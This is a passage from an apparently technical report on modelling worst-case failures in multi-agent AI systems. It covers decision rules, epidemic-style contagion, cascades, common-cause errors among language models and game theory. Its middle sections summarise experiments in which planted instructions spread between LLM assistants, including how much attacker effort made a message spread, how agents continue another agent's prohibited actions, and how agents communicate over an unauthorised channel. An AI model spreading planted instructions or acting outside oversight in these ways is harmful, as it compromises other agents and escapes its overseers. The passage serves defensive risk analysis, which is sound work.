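Britain's national risk register is of little direct use for choosing agent scenarios, because the UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions a separate government register for AI that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems.

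### The design-basis accident

In the nuclear industry, the chosen scenario becomes a test that the design has to pass. A plant must withstand a design-basis accident without losing the systems that protect the public, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident*. Other accidents are possible but so unlikely that designers did not fully allow for them. *Beyond design-basis accidents* explains that analysts still study these to find out how much the design can take.

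Newer American guidance classifies events by frequency. Event families that occur between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years of a plant's operation belong to the design basis, and rarer ones are beyond it.

For the hospital, a design-basis accident could be one wrong library reaching all 2,000 pumps overnight. The hospital would have to show that staff can restore the old library before a nurse relies on the new limits. An accident in which the checker also sent the pharmacist false summaries for a week might lie beyond the design basis. The hospital would not have to prevent all harm in that case, but it should know whether nurses could still give drugs safely without the library.

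The advantage over a reasonable worst case is that the hospital either passes or fails. The risk is that people don't consider what could happen beyond the line. In 2011 the Fukushima nuclear plant withstood an earthquake, but the tsunami that followed was larger than its designers had allowed for and went over the seawall. Moving the line further out doesn't always help, because estimates get less reliable as events get rarer. NEI, the American nuclear industry's association, wants planners to avoid relying too much on the most uncertain extremes when they choose an earthquake scenario.

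### Working back from failure

In a reverse stress test, which banks use, the analyst assumes that the whole business has failed and works out what could have caused it. The analyst needs only a definition of failure to start, not a list of scenarios.

Suppose the purchasing company fails if it loses its reserve of $1 million. Its forty agents can together spend $200,000 a day, so the reserve lasts five days if nobody checks them and no supplier cancels an order. The analyst looks for ways the morning review could lapse for five days. A four-day Easter weekend followed by one day of illness would be enough. This is far more ordinary than a thirty-day lapse, and she might otherwise have missed it because each part seems harmless.

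### Choosing between plans

Once the analyst has selected the scenarios, the company must decide how to respond, and its choice can depend on the decision rule it uses. Suppose it is considering deploying agents that might jointly break into a third party's systems. It can run them without safeguards, isolate them from one another, or not deploy them. The costs below are invented, in millions of dollars, and include the third party's losses.

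| Option | Nothing happens | Breach | Worst cost | Worst regret | Expected cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 500 | 500 | 450 | 0.5 |
| Isolated agents | 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10.05 |
| No deployment | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 50 |

**Minimising the worst cost** means comparing the options only by their worst outcomes. These cost 500, 60 and 50, so the company does not deploy the agents. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because, when outcomes are measured as gains instead of costs, it maximises the minimum gain.

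**Minimax regret** compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If $C(a,s)$ is the cost of option $a$ in scenario $s$, the regret is

$$R(a,s) = C(a,s) - \min_b C(b,s)$$

If nothing happens, the best option costs 0, so the regrets are 0, 10 and 50. If there is a breach, the best option costs 50, so the regrets are 450, 10 and 0. The options' largest regrets are therefore 450, 10 and 50, so the company isolates the agents.

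**Minimising the expected cost** requires a probability $p$ of a breach. If $p$ is 0.1%, the expected cost is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 for running the agents without safeguards, 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 60 = 10.05 for isolating them, and 50 for not deploying them. The company therefore runs the agents without safeguards.

So three reasonable rules lead to three different decisions. To find the probability at which isolation overtakes no safeguards, set their expected costs equal:

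$$500p = 10(1-p) + 60p = 10 + 50p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{10}{450} \approx 2.2\%$$

Similarly, not deploying becomes better than isolation once $p$ exceeds 80%, the point where 10 + 50$p$ = 50. A company that minimises the worst cost therefore acts as if it thought a breach more than 80% likely, while one that minimises regret acts as if the probability were between 2.2% and 80%.

The choice of scenarios can matter even more than the choice of rule. If the analyst had left out the breach, she would have chosen no safeguards under all three rules. If she instead keeps it and adds a scenario in which isolation fails to stop the breach, the company pays 10 million for isolation in that scenario and still loses 500 million. The worst regret for isolation then rises from 10 million to 460 million, and under minimax regret she would choose no deployment.

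### Finding where a plan stops working

One extra scenario should not determine the decision when nobody knows how likely it is. In robust decision making, analysts vary all the uncertain assumptions together and look for the combinations in which a plan does badly. They usually run thousands of combinations on a computer, but the example has only two unknowns.

Let $f$ be the share of breaches in which isolation fails. The expected cost of isolation is then

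$$10 + p\,(50 + 450f)$$

Comparing this with 500$p$ and with 50 gives the range of probabilities in which isolation is the cheapest option:

| Isolation fails in | Isolation is cheapest if the chance of a breach is |
|---|---|
| No breaches | 2.2% to 80% |
| A quarter of breaches | 3.0% to 24.6% |
| Half of breaches | 4.4% to 14.5% |
| Three quarters of breaches | 8.9% to 10.3% |
| More than 78% of breaches | Never |

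If isolation nearly always holds, a very rough guess at the probability of a breach is enough to justify isolating the system, but if it fails half the time, the case for it is fragile. Testing the isolation is therefore probably a better use of the company's money than refining the estimate of $p$, and it is also easier.

### The case against worst-case thinking

Critics object mainly to basing decisions on worst cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who picture a terrible outcome tend to neglect its probability. The example supports his argument. At a 0.1% chance of a breach, a company that minimises its worst cost gives up 50 million dollars to avoid an expected loss of half a million. His argument is much weaker against studying a worst case, because a company can spend a little on analysing a breach and then accept the risk.

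Sunstein also argues that strict precaution leads to paralysis, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of disaster. The example leaves this out by assuming that not deploying the agents has a fixed cost of 50. In reality, people would do the agents' work, and they make mistakes too. If those mistakes could bring the cost to 70, isolation would have the lowest worst-case cost, at 60. So the rule still produces a decision as long as the company can estimate the cost of each worst outcome. It can't help a hospital choose between two options if all the hospital knows is that patients might die under either one.

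A worst case can also distract people from what is likely. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the British civil service, told the Covid inquiry that this slowed the government's response, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*. He thought the government had focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what would probably happen. A frightening scenario is also not always enough to make people act. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report*, all four of the UK's governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected, and they still wasted February 2020.

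Precautions create risks of their own. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in Britain's GDP between February and April 2020, and earlier risk assessments had not examined the side effects of such measures. The hospital had the same problem on a small scale when it added a reference table as a safeguard and an agent edited the table. These risks are a good reason to examine how a precaution could fail before deciding whether to use it.

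The security expert Bruce Schneier complains that worst-case thinking replaces analysis with imagination. Anyone can support any position by inventing a disaster that would follow from the alternative, and opponents then have to prove that it couldn't happen. This objection is particularly serious for AI agents, because there are few incidents to check the stories against. Requiring a complete causal sequence, as STPA does, removes many of these stories. A plausibility floor removes more, but only those that are clearly implausible. The estimate for the purchasing company's thirty-day lapse was twelve times the floor, and an estimate of something that has never happened could easily be wrong by that much.

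Defenders of worst-case thinking have three main replies. The first is that an average is a poor guide to irreversible harm. If the company in the example could not survive a loss above 100 million dollars, it could rule out every option that might lose more than that, then choose the remaining option with the lowest expected cost. It would choose isolation, at an expected cost of 10.05 million dollars, and avoid the expense of giving up the agents. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. But excessive caution can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies because the hospital was too slow to update its pumps.

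Deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities, is another reason to look at worst cases. The Covid Inquiry wants planners to give less weight to likelihood partly because they often can't assess it with confidence. But experts may still know enough to give a range. Suppose they put the chance of a breach somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. The expected cost is then 0.5 to 50 million dollars without safeguards and 10.05 to 15 million with isolation. A company that assumes the worst *probability* in the range would isolate the agents, which is a far milder decision than it would make if it assumed the worst *outcome*. If the experts agreed that the chance was below 1%, having no safeguards would have the lower expected cost across the whole range, so their uncertainty wouldn't affect the decision.

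Finally, an intelligent adversary, whether an attacker or an agent working against its own reviewers, can look for the worst case and bring it about. This is the best argument for assuming the worst, but it applies only to outcomes the adversary wants and can cause. A thief who breaks into the hospital's file store may want patient records and have no interest in the drug library.

These arguments support using worst cases to decide what to study and which losses to rule out, but they don't support choosing every safeguard as if the worst were certain.

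### How AI developers choose scenarios

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

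The frameworks tend to begin with a fixed list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the company typically sets a capability threshold, tests whether its models reach it, and plans safeguards for those that do. The company has therefore chosen most of its scenarios once it has written the list. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

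None of the twelve companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Without a stated tolerance or plausibility floor, outsiders can't tell whether a company excluded a scenario as too unlikely or too mild, or overlooked it.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. Some of the scorers helped develop the approach to risk management behind the criteria, so companies that manage risk differently may lose marks. But the frameworks are public, and Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

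Thresholds for a single model are a poor way to find failures that arise between agents. The hospital's timing error requires no dangerous capability, because each agent only has to read and write files. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer could consider interactions between agents under any of these headings, but none of them mentions such interactions. Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving them out can make a risk estimate too high as well as too low.

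Testers can look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which they try to make a system misbehave without working from a fixed list of dangers. Developers could extend this to groups of agents by giving testers several connected agents and a shared file store.

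## Modelling how failures spread and strike together

The crude formula for the size of a loss, $L \approx n \times h \times T \times (1 - q)$, takes the number of failing agents, $n$, as a known input. In the worst scenarios, $n$ is often the most uncertain term. One misled agent may mislead others, one stopped agent may leave the rest with more work than they can handle, or a single flaw may cause every agent that shares it to fail. An analyst needs a different model for each of these processes, because a change that prevents one can make another more likely.

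### Contagion and the reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number $R$, the mean number of people that each infected person infects. For agents, $R$ is the mean number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. An agent can be compromised by an attacker's instruction or by another agent's mistake that it accepts as fact.

Suppose $R$ is 0.8. One compromised agent leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The expected size of the outbreak, including the first agent, is

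$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

Outbreak sizes vary widely around this mean. If the number of agents that each compromised agent compromises follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for random, independent events), 45% of outbreaks stop at the first agent, but the standard deviation of outbreak size is 10 agents. The mean also rises steeply as $R$ approaches 1, from 10 agents at $R$ = 0.9 to 100 at $R$ = 0.99, so a small error in $R$ can cause a large error in the estimated loss.

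When $R$ is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the outbreak slows only as it runs out of agents to compromise. Let $z$ be the share of a large population that is compromised by the end. If contacts are random, each agent escapes with probability $e^{-Rz}$. The share that escapes is also $1 - z$, so

$$1 - z = e^{-Rz}$$

This is the final-size equation, which comes from the epidemic theory that Kermack and McKendrick began in 1927. For $R$ = 1.5, the solution is $z \approx 0.58$. In a population of 10,000 agents, raising $R$ from 0.8 to 1.5 increases the number of compromised agents from about five to about 5,800.

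An outbreak with $R$ = 1.5 can still die out early by chance. Under the Poisson assumption, a single compromised agent starts a large outbreak 58% of the time. If a few agents do most of the spreading, as happens with some human diseases, that chance can drop to about 20%, but an outbreak that takes off still reaches 58% of the population. With a 20% chance, five incidents in a row would all die out early about a third of the time, so a short record of minor incidents is weak evidence that a major one is impossible.

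*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) expresses $R$ as the product of the number of agents that a compromised agent reaches before someone stops it and the chance that each one adopts the bad behaviour. If one of the purchasing company's agents passes a false price list to six others, and each accepts it with probability 0.25, $R$ is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. To bring $R$ below 1, the company could limit each agent to three contacts or reduce the chance of acceptance below one in six.

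The first failure in an outbreak can be rare in any single task and still be nearly inevitable across many tasks. If an agent goes wrong by itself in one task out of 10,000, and a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, the chance of at least one such failure in a day is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 63%. If the company tests only how often agents misbehave unprompted, it can estimate how often outbreaks start but not how far they spread.

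### Experiments on contagion

Wu and colleagues describe two early demonstrations from 2024. *Agent Smith* spread a doctored image through simulated agents as they interacted in pairs, and *Prompt Infection* did the same with text. Later experiments have used newer models and more realistic tasks.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people who each had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged reports and other files. The experimenters planted an instruction in one document and tracked how many assistants stored it in memory. In 36 simulated settings of 3 to 12 assistants, the instruction reached 38% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the planted instructions were harmless preferences. Instructions that would weaken security spread somewhat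 less, to 27% of the Luna assistants and 91% of the DeepSeek ones.

The experimenters also ran groups of 30 assistants, three of which started with a contaminated document, and measured $R$ for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps. These runs provide a check on the final-size equation, which becomes $1 - z = 0.9\,e^{-Rz}$ when a tenth of the population is infected at the start.

| Model | Early $R$ | Share predicted by the equation | Share reached in three runs |
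|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 58% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 85% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 70% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 71% | 90–100% |

The final-size equation's prediction is too low for three of the four models. One reason is probably that, in a group of only 30, many assistants are already infected by step 15, which lowers the measured $R$. Another is that contaminated documents stay in circulation, so clean assistants have repeated chances to read them. In one run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections could be traced to it. With three runs per model, the values of $R$ are rough, but an analyst should not treat the equation's prediction as an upper limit.

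The spread was also uneven. Across the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were the assistants whose documents had the most readers in their runs. A test that starts from an assistant few people rely on could easily make the system look safe.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in ordinary conversation by giving one of six coding agents an ideology and a drive to spread it. Belief in the supremacy of AI spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A benign enthusiasm for whales spread more easily. When the first agent could talk to only one other agent, the ideology rarely spread beyond that agent.

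In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it down. Some ideas lasted ten meetings but changed as agents passed them on. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the agents' own computer hardware and operating system. A monitor that searches for the original message could miss the later versions.

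*AgentWorm* (2026) gives values of $R$ from 2.0 to 4.2, calculated by multiplying measured success rates of 40–84% by an assumed five contacts per agent. With two contacts, the range would be 0.8 to 1.7. These values are not comparable with those in the table because they are for new infections in one round of interaction, whereas $R$ is normally the total number of infections an agent causes before it recovers.

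Wu and colleagues measured only the chance of adoption. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks. When they inherited a half-finished task in which another agent was about to take that action, they took it in 40–95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone directly asked them to take it. Testing agents with harmful requests can therefore underestimate how readily they continue another agent's harmful work. The experiment covered a single handover, so it did not show that the behaviour can keep spreading from agent to agent.

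In all these studies, people constructed the starting message. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI describes self-copying instructions that emerged while it trained its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

### Threshold cascades

A contagion model assumes that one exposure may be enough to spread a failure. Some agents instead accept information only when enough of the agents they consult already use it. Suppose each purchasing agent treats a new price list as genuine once at least a quarter of the agents it consults are using it. One mistaken agent can then convince an agent that consults four others, but not an agent that consults five, because one in five is only 20%.

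The sociologist Duncan Watts analysed this kind of spread in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002). Let $p_k$ be the share of agents with $k$ connections, $\bar{k}$ the mean number of connections and $\phi$ the threshold. In a large random network, a single failure can set off a cascade through the whole network if

$$\frac{1}{\bar{k}} \sum_{k \le 1/\phi} k(k-1)\,p_k > 1$$

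The sum covers only agents that a single failed neighbour can cause to fail. An agent with many connections is more likely to be next to a failure, which explains the factor $k$, and it can pass the failure to its other $k - 1$ neighbours. The left-hand side is therefore a reproduction number for these agents. If every purchasing agent has four connections, it equals 3, and one error can spread throughout the company. With five connections each, it equals 0 because one failed neighbour is no longer enough to make an agent fail, so the error doesn't spread.

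In the contagion model, extra connections always help a failure spread, but here one extra connection per agent stops it. An analyst who chooses the wrong model could therefore recommend a change that helps failures spread. Even with the extra connections, the network isn't safe. Watts found that most shocks die out in densely connected networks, but a rare shock in the wrong place can bring down nearly everything, including agents that looked stable.

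The evidence on planted instructions favours the contagion model. In the large groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 90% of the assistants infected after the start were infected by the first contaminated document they read. The threshold model fits better where agents vote, or where they accept a claim because several other agents repeat it.

### Overload

Agents can also fail without receiving anything false. For example, eleven agents might pass customers' requests to the right system. One of them, the hub, handles 500 requests an hour, and the other ten handle 50 each. Every agent can handle 20% more than its usual load. If one fails, the others share its requests in proportion to their usual loads.

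When a small agent fails, the load on each remaining agent rises by about 5%. The system can cope with the loss of any three small agents, which raises the load by 18%. If the hub fails, the ten small agents have to handle 1,000 requests between them, or 100 each. Each can handle only 60, so they all fail. A tester who switched off one agent at random would miss this failure ten times out of eleven.

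*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models how one failure can spread by overloading other parts of a network. Each point in the network has a capacity of $(1 + \alpha)$ times its normal load, where $\alpha$ is the spare margin, and traffic shifts to other routes when a point fails. If a few hubs carry most of the traffic, the network usually survives random failures because they tend to hit points that carry little. But removing one of the busiest points can overload others, which then fail and overload still more.

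In a system of agents, the hub may be an agent that hands out work, a search tool or a company that provides the language model. If that company's service fails and thousands of agents switch to its main competitor in the same minute, they may overload the competitor. Automatic retries make this worse, because each failed request produces more requests. The analyst therefore has to test the loss of each hub deliberately rather than rely on random failures to reveal the problem.

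### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down about 4% for the day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes. They then recovered almost as fast. In a joint report, regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced much of the fall to feedback between automated systems.

An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

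In a rough model of this feedback, each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times in the next minute, and the program then sells another $0.09m$ contracts. Selling accelerates if $0.09m$ is greater than 1, so if $m$ is above about 11. As with the two booksellers, nobody could have found this limit by testing one program alone.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. No person could have reviewed events in the time available. The causes are still disputed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader over deceptive orders he placed that day. The programs also followed much narrower rules than a language-model agent does. But the crash is good evidence that automated systems can turn one firm's ordinary decision into a market-wide failure before anyone understands what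 is happening.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose a hospital uses three checkers, each of which misses 1% of errors in a drug library. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as an ambiguous label that they all misread. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, $\beta$. If $p$ is the chance that one checker misses an error, the chance that all three miss it is

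$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3 = 0.001 + 0.0000007 \approx 0.001$$

The shared cause makes a joint miss about a thousand times more likely. A fourth checker with the same weakness would barely help, because the 0.001 probability from the shared cause would remain. Halving each checker's miss rate would halve the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to an eighth if the checkers were independent. $\beta$ is therefore the useful number to know, but companies rarely measure it.

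### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models there scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

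Researchers often express shared error as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If $n$ judges have a mean correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. They built one panel of ten judges from five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reported even smaller effective sizes for other panels.

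| Panel | Members | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents running one model, in a prediction market | 10 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 9 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Five small models, each prompted in two ways | 10 | 3.5 |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them. In Hossain and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have been in the models' training data.

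A more independent panel of models can be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different companies were right 93.3% of the time, because each was much more accurate than the small ones.

These measurements suggest that a $\beta$ of 10% is optimistic. When misses are rare, the correlation between two checkers' errors roughly equals $\beta$. The table applies this to the hospital, assuming the checkers see a million errors over several years.

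| Correlation between errors | Chance that all three miss | Errors missed in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.21, as for the small models | about 1 in 480 | 2,100 |
| 0.56, as for the leading models | about 1 in 180 | 5,600 |

The last two rows are only illustrations. The models in those tests made mistakes far more often than 1% of the time, and nobody knows whether the same correlations hold for rare mistakes.

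Adding more checkers can't remove a shared error. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They derived a limit on how accurate a majority vote can become. If each agent is right with probability $p$, an unlimited number of them would still be wrong with probability

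$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies to err. This is a different measure from the correlation between the errors themselves and usually gives higher values. For open-weight models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. At that value, checkers that are each wrong 1% of the time would still be wrong about once in 750 cases, however many of them voted. Asking the same model again helped even less, because its repeated answers were almost perfectly correlated.

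An important objection to these figures is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, so the amount of "excess" agreement depends on the baseline (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026). When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the small models' results, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. A joint miss harms the patient whatever its cause, so the hospital can estimate its risk without knowing why the models failed together. The cause matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, though, because replacing a model won't help if the label is unreadable.

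Such shared weaknesses can build up even when everyone acts carefully. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would. They called this algorithmic monoculture. Choosing the most accurate checker is sensible for one hospital, but if every hospital chooses it, one misread label can affect them all on the same night.

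Monoculture also affects contagion. Suppose each compromised agent contacts four others at random, and agents adopt a planted instruction 70% of the time if they run model A and 10% of the time if they run model B. If every agent runs A, $R$ is 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If half run each model, $R$ is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and it falls below 1 once fewer than a quarter run A. Every assistant in a given *Share-Borne AI Virus* run used the same model, so the experiment may overstate how far an instruction would spread in a mixed population.

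### Where the models fail

Anyone who can write an instruction can change an agent's chance of infection, whereas epidemic models treat that chance as a property of the disease and the people exposed to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Attackers can also adapt. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 trial runs to find a message that spread reliably among assistants using GPT-OSS-120B. For GPT-5.6 Luna it took 4,002, with little progress in the first 2,000 or so. The experimenters gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. A low $R$ may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard enough to find a message that spreads.

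Recovered agents may also lack the immunity that recovered people have in the standard epidemic model. An agent whose memory has been wiped can be compromised again by the next contaminated document it reads. Wu and colleagues therefore let recovered agents become susceptible again in their model. The failure can then persist in the population indefinitely, and the final-size equation no longer applies.

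The contact network is hard to map and can change during a failure. Wu and colleagues found a public set-up for testing agents in which two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a shared network. In the July attack, agents with separate tasks communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Even a complete map may not help much, because in the smaller settings of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the size and density of the network and the number of handovers barely correlated with how far the instruction spread. None of the models covers agents that choose their contacts or time their actions to gain an advantage. Modelling such agents requires game theory.

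An analyst can still use these models if she enters ranges instead of single values. Suppose she believes that each purchasing agent contacts three to six others and that each contact has a 10–70% chance of adopting a false instruction. $R$ could then range from 0.3 to 4.2, and the expected damage from one compromised agent from one or two agents to nearly all of them. For the worst case, she should assume that every agent is compromised. If she has time to improve only one estimate, it should be the number of contacts, because she can count them in the company's records, whereas an attacker may be able to raise the chance of adoption by rewriting the message.

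## Modelling conflict and collusion between agents

Contagion, overload and shared flaws all begin with something going wrong. Agents can also cause serious harm when each does exactly what its owner built it to do, because the choices that are best for each agent can together produce a bad result for all of them or for somebody else. The standard way to model this is game theory, the mathematics of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

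### Nash equilibrium

Suppose two hospital groups, A and B, each use an agent to buy a scarce drug from the same supplier. Each agent can order what its hospitals need or hoard by ordering far more. The table shows each group's costs in thousands of dollars, including the cost of shortages, with A's first.

| | B orders normally | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders normally** | 20, 20 | 60, 10 |
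| **A hoards** | 10, 60 | 50, 50 |

Hoarding cuts A's cost from 20 to 10 if B orders normally, and from 60 to 50 if B also hoards. The same is true for B, so both agents hoard and each group's cost is 50, although it would have been 20 if both had ordered normally.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both agents to hoard. A tester who examined either agent would find that it had correctly minimised its owner's costs, and making the agents smarter wouldn't help.

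### The price of anarchy

In *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a measure of how much a system loses when nobody coordinates it. It divides the total cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest total cost anyone could achieve:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_{s \in E} C(s)}{\min_{s} C(s)}$$

Here $C(s)$ is the total cost of a set of choices $s$, and $E$ is the set of equilibria. For the two hospital groups, the price of anarchy is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5.

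The classic example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns connected by two roads. The long road always takes an hour. The short road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. The short road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it, and everyone spends an hour. If a planner could assign the drivers, the mean travel time would be

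$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1$$

This is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where half the drivers take half an hour, half take an hour, and the mean is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The better arrangement doesn't last without a planner, because any driver on the long road can save time by switching.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that 4/3 is the highest possible price of anarchy for any road network in which travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Computer systems, however, often stay fast until they are nearly full and then slow abruptly. If the short road takes $x^{10}$ hours, the best plan puts 79% of drivers on it and the mean trip takes 17 minutes. In equilibrium the mean trip still takes an hour, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. Agents that all choose the same fast search tool over a slower one could lose efficiency in the same way.

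With a resource that can run out, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose five fishing agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each year doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If each takes 10 tonnes a year, the lake recovers every time. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third year. In an even worse equilibrium, each agent expects the others to take everything they can, so holding back would save no fish. They empty the lake in the first year and catch 100 tonnes in total. Taking 10 tonnes each per year would have yielded 1,000 tonnes over 20 years, ten times as much.

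Restraint can also be an equilibrium if the agents value future catches and would respond to overfishing by overfishing themselves. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium because nothing guarantees that the agents will reach a better one. According to Hammond and colleagues, the threat of retaliation often backfired in the 2024 GovSim simulations, because when one agent took too much, others took more and the collapse came sooner.

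The measure also depends on whose welfare the analyst counts. If two sellers undercut each other, they end up worse off, but their customers benefit. An analyst who counts only the sellers would see this competition as a failure that a cartel could fix.

### Why agents fight when both would rather settle

Conflict can destroy value even when the two sides can negotiate. Suppose company A's agent claims $100,000 from company B's, and a lawsuit would cost each company $15,000. If A has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain $45,000 from suing ($60,000 minus legal costs), and B expects to lose $75,000 ($60,000 plus legal costs). Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a lawsuit.

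**Private information** can prevent the settlement. Suppose A's evidence is either strong, with a 90% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two are equally likely. With strong evidence A will accept no less than 75, and with weak evidence it will accept 15. B can offer 75 and always settle, or offer 15 and settle only if the evidence is weak. If the evidence is strong, the low offer leads to a lawsuit that costs B 105 on average, so the expected cost of the low offer is

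$$0.5 \times 15 + 0.5 \times 105 = 60$$

This is less than 75, so B makes the low offer, and half the time the companies waste $30,000 on a lawsuit. A can't prevent this by telling B that it has strong evidence, because A would say the same if its evidence were weak.

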